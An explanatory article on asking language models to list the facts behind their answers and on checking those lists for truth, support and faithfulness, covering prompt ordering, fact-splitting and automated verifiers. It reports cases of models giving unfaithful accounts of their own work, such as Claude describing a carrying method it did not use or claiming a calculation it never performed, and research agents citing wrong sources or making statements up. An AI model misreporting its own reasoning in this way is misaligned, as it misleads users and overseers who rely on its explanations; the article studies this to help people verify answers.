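# Asking language models to list the facts behind their answers, and using the lists to check the answers

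## What it means for a model to state the knowledge behind an answer

Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which run on large language models, usually answer factual questions fluently, but often without indicating where the answer came from. One remedy is to ask the model for a short list of the facts behind its answer, written as statements that a person could look up one at a time. These statements are the model's *stated knowledge*. The practice of eliciting statements from a model goes back at least to 2021, when *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning*, by Liu, Liu and colleagues, used statements from one model, such as "Sponges eat bacteria and other tiny organisms", to help another answer commonsense questions.

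Take the question "What is the capital of the state that contains Dallas?" A model answers "Austin" and, asked for its grounds, gives two statements:

- Dallas is in Texas.
- Austin is the capital of Texas.

Anyone with an atlas can confirm both facts, and together they are enough to answer the question. It is much less obvious whether they reveal anything about how the model reached "Austin", or whether that matters to someone who only wants to know if the answer is right.

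### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It splits the question into tokens and runs a long series of calculations on them to get a probability for every token that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculations again. The calculations depend on numbers called weights, and a large model has billions of them. Training adjusts the weights, at first until the predictions fit a huge body of existing text.

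The model does not need to look anything up for this procedure. Many assistants can search the web, but a model with no search tool or document can still produce "Austin" from its weights. The knowledge a model can recall this way is called its *parametric knowledge*. The weights contain no readable entry for Texas that a user could inspect.

A reader given only the answer "Austin" therefore has to answer the question again from scratch to check it. That takes a minute for the Dallas question and perhaps an afternoon for one that combines six obscure facts. If that second answer is wrong, the reader can't tell from it which of the six facts was wrong.

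A bare answer also looks the same whether the model recalled it or made it up. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that training somewhat encourages invention, because a model always has to supply a next word. Developers train models not to make things up, with partial success. The paper describes a circuit in Claude that leads it to decline questions by default, and a competing signal, active for well-known names, that switches the refusal off. When the model recognizes a name but can recall nothing else about the person, the refusal may still switch off. The result is a *hallucination*, a false or unsupported statement that the model presents as fact.

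Models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures this with a "hallucination rate" in its test of factual recall, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to answer correctly, which also include those it answered partially or not at all. On 28 October 2026, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

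These percentages are shares of the questions each model failed to answer correctly, not of all questions. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 11% of the rest, which is about 5 wrong answers per 100 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 had a 50% rate and a net score of 48 (correct answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions), which works out to roughly 65 right and 17 wrong. Opus recalled more than Carbon but also gave more than three times as many false answers, and a reader who sees only the answers cannot tell which ones are false.

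### Truth, support and faithfulness

A list of facts gives the reader something to examine, and there are three separate things to examine it for.

*Truth* is whether a statement is correct about the world. Each statement in the list is true or false separately, so a person must be able to judge each one on its own. An *atomic statement* is a declarative sentence that makes one claim, makes sense on its own and is either true or false. "Dallas is in Texas" is an atomic statement, but "It is in Texas" is not, because the reader can't tell what "it" refers to. The first example assumes that readers won't confuse Dallas, Texas with Dallas, Oregon.

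*Support* is whether the listed statements, taken together, would be enough to establish the answer if they were all true. To judge it, a checker assumes that every statement is true and asks whether the answer could still be wrong. For statements k₁ to kₙ and an answer a, the strict version of the test is whether the statements together entail a. The Dallas list passes this test. Many real questions don't suit such a strict test, and for a choice between medical treatments, "enough" can only mean enough to satisfy a competent doctor.

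The statements are *faithful* if they describe what actually produced the answer. In the usual wording, from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an explanation is faithful to the extent that it "reflects the true reasoning process of the model". The paper distinguishes faithfulness from *plausibility*, which is how convincing people find the explanation.

Faithfulness is by far the hardest of the three to establish. Researchers cannot observe a model's decision-making directly, so they use indirect measures that rest on differing assumptions (*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 2026). In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) accept the standard definition of faithfulness as loose but the best available, and argue that the tests they examined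 do not measure it. Those tests compare a model's outputs with one another, so they show whether the model is consistent, not how it reached an answer.

### Four lists that come apart

Small changes to the Dallas example separate the three properties.

| Answer | Statements | True? | Sufficient? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | Dallas is in Texas. Austin is a city in Texas. | Yes | No | Could be either |
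| Austin | Dallas is in Oklahoma. Austin is the capital of Oklahoma. | No | Yes | Could be either |
| Austin, memorised as the ending of a familiar sentence | Dallas is in Texas. Austin is the capital of Texas. | Yes | Yes | No |
| Houston, because the weights yield Houston as the capital of Texas | Dallas is in Texas. Houston is the capital of Texas. | Second is false | Yes | Yes |

Everything in the first list is true, but the same kind of statement would support Houston or El Paso equally well. The gap is easy to see here because everyone knows that being a city in Texas does not make a place the capital. It is harder to see in a specialist field. *KNOWLEDGE or REASONING??* (2025), a study of how models work through medical and mathematical problems, describes a model that chose the drug fluorometholone when the right choice was ketotifen, which has fewer side effects. All the medical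 knowledge in the model's reasoning was correct, but the reasoning never compared fluorometholone with safer alternatives.

The same study has broader evidence that factual accuracy is separate from progress towards the answer. The researchers scored each reasoning step on whether its factual content agreed with medical textbooks and on how much it raised a second model's confidence in the correct answer. When they trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on worked medical examples, the average factual score rose from about 50 to 63 out of 100, while the average gain in confidence per step fell from 0.39 to 0.22. The gain in confidence is related to how well a step supports the answer but doesn't measure it directly, since a step can make a model more confident in an answer without establishing it.

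The second list reaches the right answer because its two errors cancel out. Its reasoning is valid, since "Austin" would follow if Dallas were in Oklahoma and Austin were Oklahoma's capital. Checking only the answer would not reveal the errors. A false statement can also be irrelevant to the answer. If the model had added "Dallas is the largest city in Texas" to the original two statements, the addition would have been false (Houston is larger), but the original two would still have supported the answer. False intermediate facts tend to accompany wrong answers, so an error in the list is a reason to doubt the answer, but it does not prove the answer wrong.

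The third list matches the original word for word, so the text doesn't show what is wrong with it. The model had memorized the whole sentence and wrote the two facts afterwards to fit, which is *after-the-fact justification*. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes the researcher Camburu, who warns against confusing a faithful explanation with a correct argument for the answer, because the correct argument exists independently of anything the model did. Anthropic's researchers found a clear case in arithmetic. Claude adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one that estimates the size of the sum and one that works out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, it describes the school method of carrying the 1, which is correct but is not the method it used. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, and learned to do sums separately, with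 no explanations to guide it.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers built a more readable stand-in for the model from units that correspond to ideas such as "Texas" or "capital", traced which units fed into which, and tested the resulting map by intervening in the real model. When they suppressed the units for Dallas, those for Texas weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the units for Texas with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". The model therefore did use the intermediate step through Texas. It also used a "shortcut" that bypassed this step, so the two-line list would have been only partly faithful, and faithfulness seems to be a matter of degree. The method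 is not ready for routine use, since it gave the researchers a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The California experiment also helps explain the fourth list, the faithful report of a false belief. "Belief" here means only that the model's internal workings yield a false fact. If the altered model had listed "Dallas is in California" and "Sacramento is the capital of California", the list would have been a fair account of how it reached "Sacramento", even though the first line is false. This is the most useful of the four lists for finding the source of an error, because the false line is where the model went wrong.

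### Confidence ratings, citations and reasoning traces

Models can attach other things to an answer, and a list of facts does a different job from each of them.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it answers "Austin, 95% sure". The confidence rating gives a reader no fact about Texas to look up. It can be tested only by collecting many answers that the model rated at 95% and checking whether about 95% of them are right. This match between stated confidence and actual success is called *calibration*. Even a well-calibrated rating doesn't show whether the doubt is about the location of Dallas or the name of the capital.

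A citation points to a document, so the reader can check that the document exists and contains the claim. Citations work well with a list because each statement in the list can have its own. Without a list, a citation may support only some of the facts behind an answer. For example, a page about Austin might confirm that the city is the capital of Texas but never mention Dallas. A model that answered from its weights can also add a citation afterwards to a page that played no part in the answer.

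The closest thing to a list of facts is the *reasoning trace*, the text that a model writes before its final answer. A trace may run to many pages and mix facts with arithmetic, false starts and repetition. *KNOWLEDGE or REASONING??* therefore had to use another model, GPT-4o, to cut each trace into steps and extract the factual claim from each one before any facts could be checked. The advantage of a trace over a list written after the answer is that it can shape the answer, because every new token depends on the text before it. But a trace can be unfaithful too. When Anthropic asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily compute, Claude sometimes wrote that it had done the calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one inside the model.

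### Why an unfaithful list can still be useful

A list of facts can justify an answer even if the model reached the answer some other way. Similarly, a proof is valid if its steps are valid, even if the mathematician first believed the theorem for poor reasons. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it answers "Austin". If Dallas is in Texas and Austin is the capital of Texas, the answer is right. A checker can use an atlas to see whether the facts are true and logic to see whether they support the answer, without access to the model's weights.

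A list that passes both checks establishes the answer. If it fails one, its statements do not establish the answer, but the model may still have reached a correct answer by some other route. A list that reads well still needs to be checked because, according to *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), the way developers train language models favours explanations that sound convincing over explanations that are faithful.

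Faithfulness matters more when no list of facts could settle the question. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. Even if the facts given about the defendant's past are all true, they do not entail that the defendant will reoffend, so the judge is relying on how the program weighed them. The worst outcome may be that the judge trusts a convincing explanation that does not match the program's actual reasoning.

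Whether the model used the facts it listed also matters for predicting its next answer. A reader who sees the two statements about Dallas will probably expect the model to answer the same question about Oakland correctly. That expectation is reasonable if the model went from city to state to capital, but if it had memorised one sentence about Dallas, the list gives no reason to expect "Sacramento".

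## How to ask for the statements

A user can ask for the facts before or after the answer. Facts listed first can change the answer, as a reasoning trace can. Once the model has written "Austin", the facts it lists can no longer change that answer, and it may write whatever fits it.

### Before or after the answer

Siegel, Heess and colleagues point out in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) that an explanation written after the answer can still be faithful. Putting the facts first doesn't guarantee that they are faithful, since the model may give the same answer it would have given without them.

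The order matters most when the answer takes working out. *Thinking Out of Order* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the same problems with instructions to write either the reasoning or the answer first. Answering first cut its accuracy by up to 67%, and when it did so on a set of school arithmetic problems, it got only about 23% right. The accuracy of LLaDA, a model that drafts the whole text at once and refines it in parallel, fell by less than 15%. This suggests that the ordinary model does badly because it has to write the answer before it has written any of the working.

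Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. (The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there.) With a ten-line prompt that made the model set out the situation and the task first, it was right in all 100 trials. Jo then put the same instructions inside two versions of a longer prompt, which also told the model to lead with specifics. The model was right in none of 20 trials with one version and 6 of 20 with the other. One reply began "Short answer: Walk." and then correctly explained why the car had to be at the car wash. Jo tested only one question, and the long prompts differed from the short one in much besides the order of facts and answer, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

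Jo's trials ran with the model's "thinking" mode off. Many current models write a reasoning trace before the visible reply, so they have done some reasoning even when the reply opens with the answer. When the reply lists the facts first, the model may still have reached its answer in the trace before listing them. *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models* (2025) reports that models often simply copy partial decisions from their reasoning into both the answer and the explanation.

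Writing the reasons first can also make the answer worse. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a system that judges statements about an image. Its developers made it answer first, so that reasoning about a wrong option could not influence the choice, and its error score fell from 0.092 to 0.050. Lists of facts carry a similar risk, known as hallucination snowballing, in which one false statement leads the model to add others that fit it.

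The best order therefore depends on what the list is for. A user who wants the facts to improve the answer should ask for them first. To check an existing answer, the user has to ask afterwards, and should read the list as an argument for the answer, not as a record of how the model found it. The user can also ask for the facts in a new conversation that doesn't include the answer, so that the model can't fit them to it.

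### Generated Knowledge Prompting

The method that Liu and colleagues published in 2021 separates the facts from the answer more thoroughly still, because one model writes the facts and another can use them. The researchers gave GPT-3, a large model of the time, an instruction, five examples of a question with a helpful statement, and a new question. They sampled 20 statements for most questions. An answering model then tried the question once on its own and once with each statement in front of it, and the method kept the answer with the highest probability from any single attempt. For a question q, statements k₁ to k_M and possible answers a, it chose the answer that maximizes

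max over m of p(a | k_m, q),

where m = 0 stands for the question without a statement.

The researchers tried this on four sets of questions. In NumerSense, the model fills in a missing number in a sentence about everyday things. CommonsenseQA and CommonsenseQA 2.0 test general common sense, and QASC covers school science. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Answering model trained for the task? | Without statements | With statements |
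|---|---|---|---|
| NumerSense | No | 64.1 | 72.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | No | 39.9 | 47.3 |
| QASC | No | 44.9 | 55.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | Yes | 85.2 | 85.3 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | Yes | 70.2 | 73.0 |
| QASC | Yes | 76.7 | 80.3 |

The statements helped untrained models most. They did not help the trained model on CommonsenseQA, which scored 85.4% even with random sentences. They were also much less helpful than the best facts available. On the QASC development questions, the untrained model scored 58% with generated statements and 77% with the facts each question was built from.

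Two experts also rated up to 50 statements from each of two tasks. Each statement had changed the model's answer from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The experts judged 83% of the statements factually correct, 72% helpful and 13% harmful. So about one in six was false, even though the method had chosen the statements that made the answering model most confident.

The researchers wrote their example statements to help answer the question without answering it, a rule that also suits a list meant as a check. One NumerSense question asks how many wings penguins have. The example supplies "Birds have two wings" and "Penguin is a kind of bird", and the researchers name "Penguins have two wings" as a poor alternative. The poor statement is true and supports the answer "two", but it is useless as a check because it repeats the answer, so a reader can verify it only by settling the original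 question. A model that wrongly answered "four" could support that answer just as well with "Penguins have four wings". The two facts about birds give the reader something else to look up.

A statement may still contain the answer. "Austin is the capital of Texas" mentions Austin but does not connect it to Dallas. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) made the same distinction when it tested whether listed facts help a model. It removed statements that explicitly linked the answer to the question and kept other mentions of the answer. For a question like "What is the capital of Texas?", the one relevant fact is the answer, so a list adds little and the reader might as well look the answer up.

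### What a well-formed statement looks like

Most of the written rules for atomic statements come from work on fact-checking, where a program cuts a long text into claims. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) requires that the claims be atomic, that no two nearly repeat each other, and that the list as a whole keep the meaning of the original and all its names, dates and figures. One of its examples is a sentence about Einstein's theory of special relativity and his Nobel Prize. Splitting the sentence at "and" leaves "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921", so the program replaces "He" with Einstein's name. The repaired sentence can then be looked up, and it is slightly wrong, because Einstein received the 1921 prize in November 1922.

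Statements can be split too finely. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of France's population, which was 64.5 million in 2026 without the overseas departments. Splitting this as finely as possible puts the date and the exclusion in separate statements, leaving the statement that France has a population of 64.5 million. Whether that is true depends on the year and on what counts as France. The prompt in *PACE* (2026) tells the model to read "atomic" as one unit of knowledge, "not as the shortest possible text fragment", and to keep together details that belong to one assertion. The drawback of keeping details together is that one wrong detail, such as the year, makes the whole statement false.

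*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) has sensible rules for a checkable claim: it should use names instead of pronouns, include the time and place if the text gives them, and be one sentence with at most one embedded clause. The paper also counts "X says Y" as a checkable fact, even if Y is speculation. That works for fact-checking a news story, but reported speech needs care in a justification because it can mislead. For example, "The mayor says the bridge is safe" can be true even if the bridge is unsafe.

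The list should also separate facts from inferences, because a reader can look up a fact but has to think through an inference. Jin, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Memory and Reasoning Ability in Large Language Models*, trained small models to label each step of their reasoning as "memory" or "reason". For example, when the question is whether mixed martial arts is totally original compared with the Roman Colosseum games, the memory steps describe each one and a reason step compares them. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, another model classified 94% of the memory steps as factual knowledge, but only 71% of the reason steps as reasoning. Putting one example in the prompt, without any training, worked nearly as well (93% and 67%). An ordinary prompt can therefore achieve most of this separation, though a checker should still look for facts among the inferences.

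It is best to ask for the fewest statements that are enough to support the answer. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy on QASC rose with the number of statements up to 20 and then declined, but a program was trying those statements one at a time, whereas a person has to check them all. If each statement has an independent 95% chance of being true, a list of three is entirely true 86% of the time and a list of ten only 60% of the time. Some of the errors in the longer list will be in statements the answer didn't need.

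A prompt can also ask for a source for each statement. This is worth doing if the model can search, since the reader can then open the cited page. A model that can't search may invent a reference, so it is better to let it write "from memory" than to require a title.

### Triples and Chain-of-Knowledge prompting

Sentences suit human readers, but programs can compare statements with a database more easily if each one is a *triple* of subject, relation and object, such as (Austin, capital of, Texas). *Boosting Language Models Reasoning with Chain-of-Knowledge Prompting* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses a prompt with worked examples, each containing a question, some "evidence triples", a short explanation and an answer. The model then writes the same parts for a new question. When asked whether it is plausible that Derrick White backhanded a shot, a model using ordinary step-by-step reasoning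 wrote that White, who plays basketball, was most likely a hockey player, and it got the answer wrong. If a model states the player's sport in a triple, a program can check it against a database and find this kind of mistake.

The method then checks each response in two ways. For the *factuality* score, a program looks for each triple in a collection of knowledge bases. If a triple is not there, a model trained on the knowledge bases estimates how plausible it is. For what Wang and colleagues call *faithfulness*, the program joins the question, the triples and the answer into one text and measures how similar in meaning it is to the explanation. By default the two scores count equally:

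C = ½ × (average score of the triples) + ½ × (similarity).

If C falls below a chosen threshold, the program adds correct triples from the knowledge bases to the prompt and the model tries again.

An after-the-fact justification would get a high similarity score as long as its parts matched, a weakness that Parcalabescu and Frank found in other tests of faithfulness. The average can also hide an error. For example, if one of three triples is false and scores 0, the other two score 1, and the similarity is 0.9, then C is 0.78. That passes a threshold of 0.75, one of the values the researchers tried.

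With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the triples raised accuracy over ordinary step-by-step prompting by 0.6 to 2.8 percentage points on six tests of commonsense and factual knowledge. Checking and retrying added another 0.7 to 1.5 points. On a puzzle about joining the last letters of words, accuracy fell from 73% to 63%. Oddly, accuracy dropped only slightly when Wang and colleagues replaced all the triples in the worked examples with random ones from the knowledge bases. The examples seem to have taught the model a format, and whether their facts were right made little difference.

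Some later methods still ask for facts first, but not as triples. Fact-and-Reflection prompting, for instance, asks for known facts, then for reflection on them, then for an answer. Fact-checking systems still use triples, and *TriQua* attaches details such as the year to them as separate labels, so that a checker can mark the year wrong and the rest right. The form makes little difference to the overall score. On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, the correlation with human ratings was 0.89 for scores based on labelled triples, 0.89 for plain triples and 0.88 for sentences.

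Developers who pass the list to other software often ask for JSON, a text format with named fields. Using JSON reduces accuracy only slightly if the model can reason first. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o solved 56% of a set of hard mathematics problems when it reasoned freely and 40% when it was prompted to reply in elaborate JSON. The smaller GPT-4o mini solved only 10% when it had to reply by filling in the fields of a function call, which in practice left it no room to reason. In *Constrained Decoding* (2026), small models that reasoned in ordinary language before writing the answer in a set format did at least as well with JSON as with plain text.

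### A prompt and two responses

The following prompt puts these choices together for a question that needs more than one fact.

> Was the Eiffel Tower already standing when Vincent van Gogh died?
>
> Think the question through before you reply. Then write three parts, in this order.
>
> FACTS. List the fewest facts that establish the answer, and no more than six. Write each one as a single sentence that makes one claim. Each sentence must make sense on its own, so use full names instead of pronouns, and give the date or place where it matters. Do not include the answer or anything you have inferred. After each fact, name the page you opened that confirms it, or write "from memory". Mark any fact you are unsure of.
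>
> INFERENCE. Explain in one or two sentences how the facts lead to the answer.
>
> ANSWER. Give the answer. If the facts do not establish it, say so.

To check an existing answer, a user can paste it after the question, keep the instructions for the facts and the inference, and drop the last part.

A good response would be:

- **Facts:** The Eiffel Tower has stood in Paris since March 1889 (from memory). Vincent van Gogh died on 29 July 1890 (from memory).
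- **Inference:** July 1890 is later than March 1889, so the tower was standing when van Gogh died.
- **Answer:** Yes.

A reader can confirm both facts in a minute. The words "has stood since" matter because the completion date alone would leave open whether the tower was still standing in 1890.

A bad response might reach the same answer with these facts:

- The Eiffel Tower was already standing when van Gogh died.
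- He died a year after it opened, in Paris.
- The Eiffel Tower is the most famous building in France.

The first line has the same fault as "Penguins have two wings". The second line can't be understood without the rest of the list, combines a date and a place in one sentence, and gets the place wrong (van Gogh died in Auvers-sur-Oise, a village north of Paris). The last line is an opinion that is irrelevant to the answer.

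### Why a model may leave out a fact it holds

Even with a careful prompt, the list may lack a fact that the answer needs, or the model may reply that it doesn't know. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that when this happens with leading models, the fact is usually in the weights.

They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, prepared ten questions about each, and put every question to 13 models eight times. To test whether a model had *encoded* a fact, they gave it the Wikipedia passage up to the point just before the fact and had it either continue the text or answer a question. The fact counted as encoded if most of the model's gradable replies to either task were right. It counted as *known* if the model, without the passage, answered four questions correctly most of the time, two in the direction of the original text and two in reverse. For example,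 the model had to say where Oasis played their first gig (the Boardwalk club) and which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, had encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without a reasoning trace, leading models still failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. The definitions account for part of this gap, since a fact counted as encoded after one success out of two but as unknown after one failure out of four. But recall also varied with how widely read the page was and with the direction of the question. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded nearly as many of the facts from the least-read pages (94.5%) as from the most-read (99.5%), but it could recall 63% of the encoded facts from the least-read pages and 85% from the most-read. GPT-5 recalled 83% of its encoded facts when the question followed the original direction and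 74% when it was reversed. On multiple-choice questions, the reverse direction was no harder for any of the 13 models.

When models built for reasoning could reason before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but failed to recall without reasoning, and at most about 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Recalling these facts required no deduction, so Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps a model recall what it has already encoded. This is another reason to let a model think before it writes the list, especially if the subject is obscure.

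If a fact is missing from the list, rewording the question probably won't help, since the researchers found no significant effect of phrasing. The study suggests that it may help to reverse the question, asking about the band instead of the club, or to offer several candidates and ask which is right. If the model then gives the missing fact, it had failed to recall it earlier, and the reader still has to check whether the fact is true.

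## Checking whether each statement is true

A reader can check two facts about van Gogh and the Eiffel Tower in an encyclopedia. For long lists, or thousands of short ones, researchers use a procedure that a program can run from start to finish:

1. Split the response into atomic statements.
2. Keep the model's own wording, mistakes included.
3. Change each statement just enough that it makes sense alone.
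4. Find evidence about it.
5. Return a verdict of true, false or undecidable.

The *verifier* is the person, program or model that gives the verdict on each statement. The procedure goes back to FActScore, which in 2023 checked single facts from biographies against Wikipedia, and to SAFE, which in 2024 looked facts up with a search engine. Researchers still use FActScore's prompt for splitting text, as *Averaging Bias* (2026) did, but newer systems have replaced the other parts. Some write a separate search query for each statement, some have a reasoning model find a passage to support each verdict, and some use a small specialised model to give the verdict.

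### Splitting the response without correcting it

A model that follows the prompt in the previous section has already done most of the splitting into separate statements. Ordinary prose needs more splitting. *Averaging Bias* split the 4,903 sentences in one collection of summaries into 23,121 statements, nearly five per sentence.

The bad response about van Gogh contained the line "He died a year after it opened, in Paris." A splitter should turn this into "Vincent van Gogh died a year after the Eiffel Tower opened" and "Vincent van Gogh died in Paris." But the splitter is usually a language model too, and it may have learned in training that he died in Auvers-sur-Oise. If it writes that instead, the verifier will confirm a statement that wasn't in the response and miss the error.

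To prevent this silent correction, *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) tells the splitter to copy each claim exactly, even if it looks wrong or contradicts another. *Averaging Bias* withholds the source document from the splitter, so the splitter can't use it to correct the summary. That works for summaries, but it can't stop a splitter from correcting a fact from memory.

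Exact copying also conflicts with making each statement understandable on its own. A prompt in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) asks for a false fact "as it is", but also as a complete sentence with names instead of pronouns. Replacing "He" with a name is a small rewrite, and if the splitter picks the wrong name, it introduces an error. Oukelmoun and colleagues call lost references the main bottleneck in their system, because a statement whose pronoun has been separated from its name can seem to contradict the source.

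Estimates of how often splitting goes wrong vary widely. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 statements split from 15 responses. Only one statement misstated the response, and 13 (3%) needed more context. In *JointCQ* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a model judged each statement in isolation and found only 62% understandable on the first attempt. Different standards may explain part of the gap. The material may also contribute, because *JointCQ* used answers to questions, and an answer often doesn't repeat the subject named in the question.

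A splitter can also leave too much in one statement. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, a recurring error was to judge a compound statement supported when the evidence covered only part of it. "Van Gogh died in Paris in July 1890" might pass because the date is right, even though the place is wrong. The wording of the prompt also matters. Tran and colleagues found that giving splitters different prompts had produced differences of up to 0.14 in a quality score that runs from 0 to 1. Published comparisons of splitters may therefore partly reflect differences in their prompts.

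### Finding evidence

Some checkers compare a statement with a text that the user supplies, such as an article the model was asked to summarise. They test only whether the text supports the statement, so they can reject a true statement if the text doesn't mention it, or accept a false one if the text contains the same mistake. To check whether a statement is true, a program has to find its own evidence, usually on the web.

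Xu and colleagues built JointCQ, which checks each statement with a search query. They trained an open model, Qwen2.5-14B, on 1,800 examples to write the statements and queries together. JointCQ sends each query to Google and keeps the top ten snippets. A second model, Qwen3-14B, reads the snippets and labels the statement correct, hallucinated or unverifiable.

When Xu and colleagues had the program search for the statement itself instead of writing a separate query, their combined score for finding false sentences without raising false alarms fell by 4.8 points out of 100. A search for "Vincent van Gogh died in Paris" may well return pages about the two years he lived there, whereas a search for "Where did Vincent van Gogh die?" targets the disputed detail.

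JointCQ, which uses search, was right 74% of the time about whether an answer contained a false statement, in a test of 1,000 answers in English and Chinese. On 206 Chinese answers from another test, it was right 81% of the time. GPT-4.1 on its own was right 67% and 73% of the time, so search helped.

The researchers think most of these errors arise before the verdict. They labelled 100 statements by hand, using the same search snippets the verifier had read. The verifier agreed with the human label on 91% of the 93 statements that the snippets could settle. This figure does not account for cases where the snippets misled both the people and the verifier.

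Sometimes the search finds nothing useful. Xu and colleagues counted unverifiable answers as free of hallucination, which made little difference to their results because there were only 16 in the set of 1,000. The same rule would be risky for a list of facts, because a web search would find no evidence against an invented detail about an obscure person, and the detail would pass. The verifier in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) labels a statement as supported only if the evidence supports it, and has separate labels for unverifiable and irrelevant statements.

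If the model cited a page for each fact, the checker can start with that page. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) check reports by research agents, which are systems that run long web searches and write up what they find. Their program first compares each statement with the cited documents. If those don't support it, the program searches everything else the agent retrieved. If it finds support there, the agent cited the wrong source. Otherwise, as far as its sources show, the agent made the statement up. In tests of six agents on 100 questions chosen because they tend to cause hallucinations, 10–15% of statements had no support and another 7–21% had the wrong citation. A reader who opened only the cited page would reject both kinds of statement, although those with the wrong citation may need only a better one.

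### Reaching a verdict

With the evidence in hand, the bad response about van Gogh comes out as follows.

| Statement | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower was already standing when Vincent van Gogh died. | Builders finished the tower in March 1889, and van Gogh died on 29 July 1890. | True |
| Vincent van Gogh died a year after the Eiffel Tower opened. | The tower opened to the public in May 1889, about 14 months before he died. | True if "a year" means "about a year" |
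| Vincent van Gogh died in Paris. | He died in Auvers-sur-Oise. | False |
| The Eiffel Tower is the most famous building in France. | There is no agreed measure of fame. | Undecidable |

The second statement is so vague that a lenient verifier would pass it and a strict one would not, though neither would be wrong about the history. The wording "in July 1890" would have avoided this disagreement. Searching cannot settle the last statement, so "undecidable" is the right verdict and does not mean that the search failed.

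Language models verify claims better when they have to find evidence for each part of a claim. In *CLATTER*, Eliav, Cattan and colleagues (2025) instructed models to split a claim into parts, look in the source for a passage that supports or contradicts each part, and label the part supported, contradicted or neither. The model accepts the claim only if every part is supported.

Eliav and colleagues tried this with eight models on three sets of AI-written claims, each with a source text. The four models trained to reason before answering gained an average of 3.8 percentage points compared with simply asking for a verdict. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, rose from 73% to 80% on one set. The other four models gained about half as much, and on summaries of dialogue three of them got slightly worse and one got much worse.

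The researchers then added the instructions one at a time, using a smaller sample. These are the average scores across the three sets:

| Instructions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Give a verdict | 74.1% |
| Also split the claim into parts | 73.3% |
| Also separate "contradicted" from "neither" | 75.0% |
| Also find the evidence for each part | 76.4% |

Splitting claims into parts did not help on its own, but finding evidence did. A hand check of two of the reasoning models suggests why. They identified the right passage, or correctly found none, for about 70% of the parts without instructions and 97–98% with them. Although the check covered only 40 claims, it gives reason for caution when asking a model for a list of facts, because listing the facts makes an answer easier to check but does not verify it.

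Verifiers are also less accurate on some subjects than others. Zhan and colleagues' verifier correctly judged 95% of the claims in FEVER, a standard set based on Wikipedia, but only 87% of those in SciFact-Open, which covers scientific research.

### When one statement fails

A program that checks a whole response has to combine the verdicts on its statements into one. An average can hide a false statement among true ones, as with the Chain-of-Knowledge score described earlier. HallDetect, the system by Oukelmoun and colleagues, instead flags the response if even one statement fails.

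HallDetect checks statements against a supplied text. It uses a model with 435 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that does nothing but estimate whether a passage supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. The program cuts the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces, which gives at most 31 overlapping passages, and compares every statement with every passage. The score of a statement c is

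Score(c) = (highest probability of support in any passage) − (highest probability of contradiction in any passage).

The researchers illustrate this with a news story in which a city council approves a transit plan, the mayor praises it, and one council member votes against it. A model's summary of the story makes three claims. The probabilities below are made up for the example.

| Claim | Support | Contradiction | Score |
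|---|---|---|---|
| The council approved a $4.2 million plan to extend the light-rail line. | 0.93 | 0.04 | +0.89 |
| Mayor Ortiz opposed the expansion. | 0.18 | 0.86 | −0.68 |
| The new stations will feature underground parking. | 0.06 | 0.21 | −0.15 |

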